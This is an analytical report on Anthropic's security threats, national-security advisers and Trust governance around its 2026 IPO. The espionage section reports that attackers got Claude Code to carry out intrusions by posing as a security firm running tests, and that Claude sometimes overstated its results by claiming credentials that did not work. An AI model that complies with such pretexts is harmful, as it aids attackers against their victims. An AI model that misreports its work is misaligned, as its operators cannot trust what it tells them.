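Anthropic warned investors that nation-states, or hackers they sponsor, could gain access to its models and other proprietary data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warning appears in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks in such filings. They do so partly to stop investors from complaining later that nobody warned them. The warning therefore doesn't show that a state has broken in, or how likely Anthropic thinks a break-in is.

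### Recruiting or coercing insiders

An employee with the right access can get past defences that would delay a foreign hacker for months. Anthropic told investors that someone could seek a job there under a false identity to reach proprietary information, and that outsiders could pressure existing employees to share sensitive data. An employee who is pressured may have joined honestly and worked well for years, so a background check at hiring would find nothing. The company therefore needs a way for employees to report pressure without fearing for their jobs.

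Besides weights, insiders can give away the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to obtain this knowledge and proposes a separate scale of five security levels. Much of the knowledge is in people's heads, and an outsider can pick up some of it from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, Amodei spoke of secrets worth $100 million that amount to a few lines of code, according to TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*, a Romanian report of his remarks. He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding.

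He offered no case as proof, but prosecutors have alleged at least one. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google software engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

The main defence is to give each person only the access their job requires. NBC LA's *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* lists several of Anthropic's measures, including clearance levels for different kinds of data, role-based permissions, training on insider risk, rewards for reporting it, and office searches for surveillance devices. These policies date from October 2024, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, a corrected version of the same story.

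Such measures protect model weights better than they protect training methods. A company can deny most of its staff access to the weights, but researchers need to discuss a training method to improve it. They also take what they know with them when they change employers. Each extra restriction slows honest employees, who are nearly all of the staff, and the company may not have a spy to stop.

### Copying a model through its answers

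Distillation trains a weaker model on a large number of answers from a stronger one, so it requires no break-in or insider. If those answers include step-by-step reasoning, the weaker model can learn to imitate the method as well as the result. The weaker model's developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts and use the grades for training. The copy may be worse in many respects, but it costs much less than developing the same abilities independently.

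Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledged that the technique is legitimate and widely used. But the company complained that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) questioned where illicit distillation ends and standard industry practice begins. Also in February, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect answers systematically, according to Just Security.

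Anthropic soon reported much larger numbers of exchanges. In June it told two US senators in a letter that operators linked to Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, through almost 25,000 accounts, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September it attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The two periods overlap, so the figures should not be added together. The table compares Anthropic's February and September figures. Most of the September figures come from a summary in unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

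| Company accused | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May–July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May–July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Z.ai | not named | over 3.4 million, June–July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000, March–April |
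| SenseTime | not named | no figure; accused of buying logs of Claude conversations |

Anthropic also accused Moonshot of secretly passing requests from users of its chatbot, Kimi, to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot passed on nearly 300,000 requests in ten days. If that is right, Kimi's users were unknowingly sending their requests to an American company, and some requests contained sensitive material, including working login details for a body connected with Russia's defence ministry.

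Outsiders can't examine the logs behind these claims. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, payment patterns and account data that in some cases matched the public profiles of staff at the Chinese companies. The 8 September joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA offers some support, though the agencies may have relied partly on what the developers told them. The advisory names six companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's September list. MeriTalk reports that the targets included OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models as well as Claude.

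The Chinese state's role is less clear. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies wrote that the companies had probably acted with the government's awareness. That is a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them to act. CyberScoop also quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations as groundless and told Washington to stop making them. Alibaba did not immediately respond when asked about Anthropic's September claims.

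Anthropic says that a distilled model is unlikely to retain the original's safeguards, and that a foreign developer could pass its abilities on to military and intelligence services. It also argues that distillation makes Chinese companies look more inventive than they are, and so makes US export controls on chips look less effective than they are. Distillation on this scale needs advanced chips, which Anthropic counts as another reason to restrict them. Anthropic has long supported those controls and competes with the companies it accuses, so it has an interest in this reading. The same facts can also suggest that the controls will delay rivals less than their supporters hope, if rivals can obtain a large part of a model's ability by asking it questions.

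Defenders look for many accounts that ask similar questions about the same valuable skills, then close the accounts or make the answers less useful for training. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, reported early evidence that new methods had cut the harvested data by around 90 to 99 percent, though Anthropic measured this itself. If the same cut applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 and 15 million would still get through. The higher figure is close to the 16 million exchanges that alarmed Anthropic in February.

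### Using the public product for espionage

A rival state's spies can also use a company's AI model to do their work. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a hacking campaign by a group that it labelled GTG-1002 and blamed on the Chinese state. *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, NDTV Profit's article on the company's registration statement, reports that the group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into attacking roughly 30 targets around the world, and that a limited number of the intrusions succeeded.

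In its original report, Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. The operators had gotten Claude to cooperate by telling it that it was helping a security firm with legitimate tests. Anthropic also admitted that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which limited how much it could do unsupervised.

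Some security specialists were sceptical. Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other defenders use to search their own systems for the same intruder. Without them, outsiders could not check much of Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler of the Phobos Group, a security firm, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Both objections concern how much the AI achieved, and neither shows that the campaign was invented. The small number of successes is consistent with a modest estimate of what the AI achieved.

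Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September report, gives outsiders more to check. Its main espionage case concerns a group whose methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group had planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in drone technology. It used AI to detect when security products recognised its malware, and then to rewrite the malware until they no longer did. This time Anthropic listed malware and indicators of compromise, and Microsoft had already described one of the group's techniques in July. Microsoft's report makes the account of the intrusions more credible, but the evidence that Claude was used in them still comes from Anthropic.

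Anthropic concluded that the methods of GTG-1002 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, down to lone individuals. It no longer considers the skill of an operation a reliable sign that a state is behind it, which makes it harder for a government to know whom to blame.

The company can close an account, but by then the user may already have built what they wanted. In Mali, a consultant whom Anthropic linked to the state security service used Claude to build a surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so banning the consultant did not shut it down.

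### Which decisions reach the directors?

Managers handle most of this without the board. Directors become involved when a defence is expensive, delays a product, affects many employees or customers, or changes the company's relations with a government. These decisions depend partly on engineering and partly on judgement about what an adversary wants and would do.

| Decision | What engineers can estimate | What takes security judgement |
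|---|---|---|
| Security spending | What a defence costs and which attacks it would stop | Which attacker to prepare for |
| Staff vetting | How much access each job needs | Which signs of deception or pressure deserve an inquiry |
| Access by country | How reliably the company can identify a customer's location and owner | Which governments and owners to exclude |
| Delay of training or release | How much safer the extra weeks would make the model | How likely theft is in the meantime, and who would attempt it |
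| Telling a government | What happened and which systems it affected | Whom to tell, how soon, and what they might do |

Once the board has decided which attackers to defend against, security spending is mostly an engineering matter. The choice between preparing for criminals and preparing for a state's best hackers is much harder to delegate, because it can take staff away from the company's products. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to security and other safety work by the end of November and was moving over 100 more, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

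Vetting requires a different kind of judgement. A board could tell managers to reject applicants from rival countries, but this simple rule would turn away many able and loyal researchers and miss a citizen whose gambling debts a rival state could exploit. Someone who has run counter-intelligence inquiries should know which warning signs have proved useful and how often innocent people show them.

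Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security. The distillation campaigns got around this through resellers. The company also told investors that its customer checks vary with how customers buy access. When the Commerce Department placed export restrictions on two of its models in June 2026, Anthropic disabled them for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Reuters (*Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Directors who want to exclude one country therefore need to ask the engineers how many others they might have to cut off with it. Anthropic has also warned that future US measures could stop it from serving customers linked to China (Zhou, *The China Clause*, 2026).

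A simple calculation with partly invented numbers shows how the two kinds of knowledge combine in a decision to delay. Amodei puts the American lead over major Chinese developers at rarely more than six to 12 months. Suppose that it is nine, that a delay to improve security costs 1.5 of them, and that a theft of the weights would wipe out the whole lead. Let t be the chance of theft without the delay and u the chance with it. The delay preserves more of the expected lead if:

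(1 − u) × 7.5 > (1 − t) × 9

If t is 30 percent, the right-hand side is 6.3, and the delay is worthwhile only if it brings the chance of theft below 16 percent. If t is 10 percent, the right-hand side is 8.1, and even perfect security would not make up for the lost time. Engineers can give some idea of how much six weeks' work would reduce the risk. But t also depends on how much a foreign intelligence service wants this model and what it is willing to risk, which people who have studied such services are better placed to judge.

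The calculation leaves out the harm a stolen model could do, which is a reason to delay even when t is small. It also assumes six weeks will be enough, but Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if they aren't. The company also postponed the general release of some advanced models, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

When to tell a government about a suspected theft is the security decision that depends least on engineering. Investigators may need weeks to establish what the intruder took, while an intelligence agency might recognise the intruder within a day. An early report can therefore help both the company and the government, but it may be wrong, and the company can't control what officials do with it. A public accusation might warn other companies but also prompt the intruder to change methods. Directors can agree in advance which events require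 a call within hours, who makes it and which agency receives it.

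## Why do AI developers seek advisers from security and diplomacy?

To judge how badly a foreign intelligence service wants a model, directors need help from someone who has studied such services. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it recruited a former head of the NSA. Anthropic has given different reasons for its appointments, and developers probably also have motives they have not announced.

### What the companies said

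OpenAI announced on 13 June 2024 that Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, had joined its board (OpenAI, 2024). He had led the NSA and US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in computer networks. The reasons it gave were almost entirely about cyber defence. OpenAI wanted to protect its training supercomputers, model weights and customers' data, and to learn how AI could help hospitals, schools and banks detect attacks. It didn't mention China or competition between states.

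A year later, Anthropic gave broader reasons for choosing Richard Fontaine as a trustee, and it did not ask him to work on computer security. It cited the global balance of power and its commitment to "supporting democracy and global stability".

In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced another trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy research institute. Buddy Shah, the Trust's chair, called AI "a defining factor in geopolitical competition" and said governments were adopting it quickly. But Cuéllar is also a lawyer who sat on California's Supreme Court, co-led the state's working group on frontier models and served in three presidential administrations. That experience is at least as useful for understanding American regulators as it is for understanding foreign ministries.

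The National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, which Anthropic set up in August 2025 with 11 members, has a more practical purpose. Anthropic wanted it to find "high-impact applications" that would strengthen the United States and its close allies in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis. Fontaine also sits on the council, so Anthropic has given two different reasons for wanting his involvement.

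Some of the variation reflects differences between the positions. A director oversees the company's own security, whereas Anthropic created its council to work on products and partnerships for government.

### Six possible motives

Companies write these announcements to make a good impression. Anthropic's statements to investors before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 are a useful check, because investors can sue a company that misleads them.

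Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists national security among four fields in which trustees should have expertise, alongside AI safety, public policy and social enterprise. The founders wrote in a letter to investors that selling AI to governments helps "build technological state capacity", according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). They mentioned work on child services, social security and intelligence collection.

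The company also warned that its political positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in public procurement, and visa decisions that affect its staff, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report based on Politico's coverage. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* adds that the damage could spread to commercial customers and partners. Beijing could respond to American restrictions by limiting access to US models, as Zhou reports, and tension with China could interrupt the supply of chips from Taiwan, according to NDTV Profit.

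On the day of the listing, Amodei addressed the public more directly, promising that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to have confidence in its systems, whatever the pressure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his message.

The table sets these statements beside what each motive would lead a company to do and what the companies did.

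| Motive | In the companies' words | What would support it | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand state threats | OpenAI: "increasingly sophisticated cyber security threats" | They pick people who have run cyber defence and let them oversee security | OpenAI put Nakasone on its Safety and Security Committee; Anthropic's council includes Dave Luber, a former NSA cybersecurity director |
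| Judge dangerous uses | Anthropic: "responsible national security applications" | They pick weapons specialists and involve them in testing | Anthropic's council includes two former heads of the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, but the announcement gives them no role in testing |
| Win government contracts | Anthropic: "deepen our public-private partnerships" | They pick people who know how governments buy, while launching products for government | Anthropic's council includes a former acting defence secretary and a senator who oversaw defence spending; the company was already selling to the Pentagon |
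| Manage governments that can restrict the company | Anthropic, quoted by Mint: possible "material revenue losses or business disruptions" | They pick people from both parties and from the agencies that can restrict it | Anthropic's council has members from both parties, but no member's biography mentions the Commerce Department |
| Deal with foreign governments | Anthropic: "closely allied democracies" | They pick former ambassadors or people from allied countries | All 11 council members made their public careers in the United States, and no biography lists an ambassadorship |
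| Gain public trust | Amodei, quoted by Hindustan Times: "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" | They pick respected outsiders and let them criticise the company in public | The announcements of Nakasone, Fontaine and Cuéllar each quote the new member praising the company |

The evidence on state threats is the most straightforward. Nakasone's career matches OpenAI's stated reason, and his committee deals with the subject he knows.

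The council's party balance is good evidence that Anthropic also wanted to manage its relations with Washington. Its members include former national security advisers to a Republican Speaker of the House and a Democratic leader of the Senate. A company that wanted only technical advice would have little reason to consider party, but one that expects elections to change who regulates it would have a reason to include both. The lobbying firm Fierce Government Relations has also registered Anthropic as a client, so the council is at most one of several ways for the company to reach officials. The absence of anyone from the Commerce Department looks like an oversight now, since Commerce imposed the export restrictions of June 2026, but Anthropic may not have expected trouble from that department in August 2025.

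An AI company's dispute with one government can quickly cause trouble with others. The technology analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) during the June dispute that foreign customers might gradually move to AI models built in their own countries, though he thought Europe had no real alternative. The company would then need someone to persuade allied governments that an American supplier is still dependable. Anthropic has mostly given that work to staff, including the global affairs chief it named in August 2026, and there is little evidence that it chose trustees or council members for this purpose.

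Some trustees made their names outside security. Christopher Stubbs is best known as an astrophysicist, and Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. This suggests that the trustees want eminent people from several fields, which fits both a desire for public trust and a need for wide advice. But audiences respond to prestige differently, so a former NSA director may reassure a bank while alarming customers who worry about surveillance.

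A company can also have several motives for hiring the same adviser. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to documents The Intercept obtained in a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). An ordinary model may refuse to summarise a captured bomb-making manual, which makes it useless to an analyst whose job is to read such manuals. A former intelligence officer could help decide which refusals to remove and which to keep. This advice would make the product both safer and easier to sell, and nobody could tell from the result which the company cared about more.

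### How much do sales explain?

Some outsiders saw Anthropic's council mainly as a way to win business. In Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*, Luke James described the council as a bid for a lasting place in a well-funded market. He expected the rewards to include steady contracts, priority access to scarce chips and a say in public-sector AI standards.

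Anthropic was pursuing that market. By August 2025 it had introduced Claude Gov, a set of models only for US national-security customers, which according to Tom's Hardware "refuses less" when handling classified material. It also had a $200 million agreement to develop prototypes for the Defense Department and had offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1. It announced Fontaine's appointment in June, one day after announcing Claude Gov.

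That one-day gap is weak evidence. Recruiting a trustee takes time, so both plans must have been under way for some time, and the company could choose when to announce each. The timing is consistent with a sales campaign, but also with the trustees deciding, as the company's military work grew, that they needed someone who understood it. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, so knowing who first suggested Fontaine, and when, would be more informative.

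The main evidence against a sales motive is that government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to the prospectus figure that Mint reports. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* gives total revenue of $5.0 billion for 2023, 2024 and 2025 together, so 1 percent of revenue in any one of those years is less than $50 million. But 1 percent of revenue for the first nine months of 2026 is about $332 million, based on the $33.24 billion reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

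The share is small now partly because other sales have grown so fast. In the first half of 2025, when Anthropic chose Fontaine, the company's revenue was only $1.163 billion. The $200 million agreement equals 17 percent of that. If the Pentagon paid the full amount evenly over two years, each six months of payments would total $50 million, or about 4 percent of that first-half revenue. Managers planning in mid-2025 could reasonably have expected government to become a substantial part of the business.

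The figure is a poor measure of what the company wanted for other reasons too. A product priced at $1 brings in almost no revenue, however many officials use it, but a company may offer it at that price in the hope of selling more later. In February 2026, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, which presumably reduced sales. A bank may also be more willing to buy a model if it knows that an intelligence agency uses it, but the bank's payments would count as commercial revenue.

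Anthropic has also turned down government business. In February Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's demands on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. This shows that Anthropic would not accept just any terms to win a contract, but it may still have wanted the business.

OpenAI has published no comparable share. It submitted a confidential draft prospectus to regulators in June 2026, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. The same source cites reports that OpenAI expects about $36 billion in revenue for 2026. Like Anthropic, Google and xAI, OpenAI received a Pentagon prototype contract. If OpenAI's contract is also worth $200 million, and the company received all of it in one year, it would equal about 0.6 percent of that expected revenue. OpenAI's president, Greg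 Brockman, says corporate customers now provide most of the company's revenue, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*, a Russian report that cites Reuters.

Mint reports that SpaceX, which makes both rockets and AI models, told investors that strong relationships with US agencies are critical to its business. The government is a major customer for rockets, so this statement is weak evidence of how important SpaceX's AI sales are.

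The advisory council, whose stated purpose is to find applications for government, probably exists largely to support sales. Sales are a weaker explanation for the choice of trustees, who don't profit from contracts. Nakasone's appointment is harder to judge without OpenAI's figures, but his committee works on the company's own security.

### What former officials bring, and what they lack

A company can read the published rules on export controls or hire a lawyer to explain them, but it is much harder to find out how officials will decide a case the rules don't settle. In Washington, departments usually argue over a security decision in a series of committees, each made up of more senior officials than the last. The National Security Council's staff organise these meetings, and the president may see only the options that remain at the end. Someone who has sat in them knows which department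 is likely to object, who drafts the paper the others will discuss, and when a letter from a chief executive would come too late.

Fontaine worked on the National Security Council's staff. Christopher Fonzone, another member of Anthropic's advisory council, was the security council's legal adviser and later became general counsel to the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. Someone like Fonzone could tell a company whether an official's threat rests on a power the government has used before. An outside lawyer might reach the same answer, but with less sense of how serious the official is about the threat.

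Former officials can also bring personal trust that a company would find hard to acquire otherwise. Suppose an official is considering restrictions on a new model. She will probably be guarded with the developer's lobbyist, whose job is to argue against them. She might tell a former colleague who has kept confidences for 20 years that the proposal is serious and that one specific safeguard would satisfy her department. The company could then offer the safeguard before either side has taken a public position. Some former officials also hold a security clearance, which allows them to receive classified information if an agency decides to share it.

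This trust is personal, and it becomes less useful as the adviser's contacts retire or lose their posts after elections. A former official of one party may have little credibility with an administration of the other. Such relationships may also be unfair, because a company with well-connected advisers may get a warning that a smaller competitor doesn't.

Former officials usually lack knowledge of how AI models work. None of the 11 biographies of Anthropic's council members mentions research in machine learning, the field that studies how computers learn from data. Some members have technical backgrounds. Jill Hruby directed Sandia National Laboratories, a centre of nuclear-weapons engineering, and Luber spent much of a 38-year career on cybersecurity. That work would not have taught them how to tell whether a test of an AI model measured what it was supposed to.

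For example, a test might show that a model gives novices little help in making a dangerous pathogen. A weapons expert could say what equipment and skills the novices would still need, but she might not notice that the engineers had set up the model badly and that it could do far better with different instructions. Unless she can call on independent specialists, she has to rely on the employees whose work she is meant to question.

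*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a related criticism, that the Trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, although the prospectus puts AI safety first among the four fields of expertise. Experience of government can help trustees recognise a badly run institution, but it doesn't enable them to judge whether a model is safe.

Former officials also lose access to current intelligence when they leave, unless an agency gives them new access for a specific purpose. Nakasone had left government before OpenAI appointed him in June 2024, more than a year before Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 hacking campaign. His knowledge of how states organise such operations should stay useful longer than his knowledge of their tools and targets. He also can't tell colleagues the secrets he still remembers, so they may have to accept a warning from him without seeing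 the evidence behind it.

### Should democracies lead in AI?

Amodei's belief that democratic countries should keep the lead in AI helps explain which experts Anthropic recruits. When the Trust appointed Fontaine, Amodei called this lead "essential for both global security and the common good". The founders give part of the reasoning in their letter, where they express the fear that authoritarian governments will use AI for surveillance and repression, and so become much harder to remove. They therefore want Anthropic to work with free societies to "provide a counterweight to authoritarian abuse".

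The argument assumes that someone will build very powerful AI whatever Anthropic does. If so, a company that stands aside may only let a less careful developer or a dictatorship take its place. It also assumes that being ahead brings lasting power, which Fearon and Horowitz give reasons to doubt.

Someone who accepts this argument will want advisers who can help the United States and its allies stay ahead. Fontaine's research institute, CNAS, has said that government access to computing power will play a "decisive role" in whether the United States leads in AI, according to Tom's Hardware. Two other council members sit on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China. No council member comes from the allied democracies that the council is also supposed to help. People who think the rivalry itself is the main danger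 are less likely to be invited, so Anthropic may hear their objections less often.

The pattern has exceptions. Hruby has worked on arms control, and Cuéllar led an institute devoted to international peace. OpenAI did not mention democratic leadership in its reasons for choosing Nakasone, a general.

Critics reply that trying to stay ahead intensifies the race and makes all the competitors less careful. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the danger of conflict rises when each side tries to slow only the other. The Chinese government already resents American efforts to hold China back, and openly aiming to keep China behind gives its leaders less reason to accept limits.

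Defenders of a lead can answer that a developer far ahead of its rivals can afford to be careful, whereas one that is barely ahead cannot. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model gives some support to both sides. Consider its version in which every team knows every other's capability. The leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety level s, while e is enmity, as before. The runner-up could overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also the value it expects from winning. If it stays behind, it expects s × (1 − e). It will overtake if:

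s − Δ > s × (1 − e), which means s > Δ / e

The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above Δ / e without losing its place. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, it can choose at most s = 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. If chip controls doubled the lead to 0.6 and left enmity unchanged, it could choose complete safety. But if the controls also doubled enmity to 1, the limit would still be 0.6 and the chance of disaster would still be 40 percent.

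In this inequality, enmity is how bad the runner-up would consider the leader's success. In the real contest, that depends on what Chinese leaders expect an American victory to mean for them. Nobody can measure this expectation, but American policy and the statements of American companies can change it. Staying ahead is more likely to reduce the danger if it comes with believable assurances about how the winner would behave. People who have negotiated with rival governments would be useful for providing those assurances, but Anthropic's announcements say little about wanting them for that purpose.

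In September 2026, Amodei urged the global industry to slow down, arguing that "even an extra year or two" of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). But he estimates that the American lead is rarely more than a year. If only American companies slowed down for a year or two, they would lose that lead and might fall behind. To get the time he wants, he would need China to slow down too, or export controls to hold it back much further. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic will not pace development on its own and wants the rest of the industry to join in. The delay Anthropic announced in November is far short of a year.

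Alex Randall of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the harms of digital technology, has replied to the founders' letter that surveillance is a danger in democracies as well as in foreign dictatorships. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, kept files on a third of the population but never had enough officers to read them. AI can read such files and combine a person's location records, video and financial data. As Freedom Bunker summarises it, Randall's argument applies to any government that buys such a system.

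Anthropic's rules partly address this. They forbid customers to use its models for mass surveillance, including domestic surveillance, or for fully autonomous weapons, and the company says keeping these limits has cost it revenue. According to the prospectus, the Pentagon suggested that it could force Anthropic to drop them under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. A general commitment to democratic leadership gave the company no guidance on how to respond to that threat from an elected government.

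## What can a national-security expert do as a trustee of Anthropic?

When the Pentagon raised the Defense Production Act, Anthropic's executives and directors had to decide how to respond, and the trustees had no vote. How much a trustee such as Fontaine can influence such a decision depends on the Trust's legal terms. Anthropic first described those terms in 2023 and created new classes of shares alongside them before it went public in November 2026.

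### A trust with a purpose and no beneficiaries

The Trust grew out of a simpler body, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, which Anthropic wrote into its agreements with early investors in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic explained that year that it had used the time to look for legal weaknesses in the design and find suitable members. It then amended its charter to create the Class T share, which it gave to the Trust.

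The Trust is a "purpose trust" under the common law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated. Most trusts have beneficiaries, who can sue a careless trustee, but a purpose trust has an aim instead. The Trust's aim is the same as Anthropic's, and the trustees must use their powers to make sure that the company responsibly balances shareholders' financial interests with its other duties as a public benefit corporation. A trustee who fears that a foreign state will steal a model therefore has a legal basis for acting on that fear, even if shareholders would make more money by taking the risk.

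Humanity can't sue a trustee who neglects this duty, so someone else must be able to. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an outside analysis of the charter as it stood before the listing, mentions a separate trust agreement, then unpublished, that lets Anthropic and its shareholders "enforce" the Trust. According to the analysis, most of their power over the trustees probably comes from that agreement. If so, those who can sue the trustees include the company the trustees are supposed to watch.

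The Trust is meant to have five members, and Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Under the 2023 rules, trustees serve one-year terms, elect their own successors, and consult the company about new members. A trustee who displeases the chief executive can therefore stay if the other trustees agree. If they lose confidence in a trustee, they can let the term expire instead of dismissing him.

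Trustees receive pay but no equity, as Anthropic said when it announced Bernanke's appointment, so a fall in the share price would cost them nothing. Each of the seven founders had between 241 and 246 million Class A shares at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price of $83, each holding is worth about $20 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but a fall in the share price would still cost each of them, or the causes they support, a great deal of money.

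The trustees also advise the company, and they have a right to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter it or its business. Notice gives them time to object but not a veto, and Anthropic's 2023 account mentions no general right to inspect records or question employees. This matters for a trustee with a security background, who needs good information to judge a threat well. If management doesn't mention that a customer in a foreign ministry has been behaving oddly, a former intelligence officer on the Trust is no better placed to notice it than an economist.

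### Five kinds of shares

Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November (WBUR, *Anthropic begins trading on the Nasdaq*, 2026). The company's registration statement divides them into five classes, and voting rights are largely separate from ownership of the business.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
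| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| T | The Trust | Election and removal of the Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The final prospectus kept this arrangement, according to Libnanews, a Lebanese news site that examined its voting rules. Public investors can't outvote the founders on general matters, and they have no vote on the directors the Trust elects.

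According to the cover of Anthropic's registration statement, the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who form a majority of the board. The Tech Portal puts that majority at four of seven seats. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a limit on that authority. The trustees elect three directors by themselves, and the other shareholders elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

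The two accounts are compatible if the seventh director occupies the fourth Class T seat. The Trust's majority is then only nominal, because it can fill three seats freely but needs the founders' cooperation to fill the fourth. A detail in KSL's version of the Reuters report on the filing makes this more plausible. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder elects most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power to elect directors. It is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on the nominating committee, where she can help decide who gets the seventh seat.

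The trustees also cannot dismiss the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed this in TheWrap's 2023 article *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit reads the registration statement the same way. To get a new chief executive, the trustees have to elect directors who support the change.

The board had six members and one vacancy in September 2026. Shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the investor Yasmin Razavi, and Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The third director on the Trust's side appears to be Chris Liddell, who worked in the White House during Trump's first term. Jay Kreps, a software executive whom the Trust had elected earlier, left in May. With three directors on each side, the empty seat was probably the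 one that can be filled only with the founders' consent.

Hastings is the lead independent director. According to KSL, Narasimhan and Liddell make up the safety and risk committee, so they prepare the board's decisions on the subject for which the Trust exists. The Trust apparently chose both of them. Narasimhan knows how a heavily regulated company tests a dangerous product before selling it, and Liddell knows how the White House works. Neither has had a career in intelligence, military operations or AI research.

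### When the founders can overrule the trustees

The seven founders hold the Class F share through a company called Founder LLC, where each has one vote. A majority normally decides how to use the share, so four people can direct 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not one of the seven. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F vote generally splits in the same proportions as the votes of Class A shareholders, which would leave the decision to the public.

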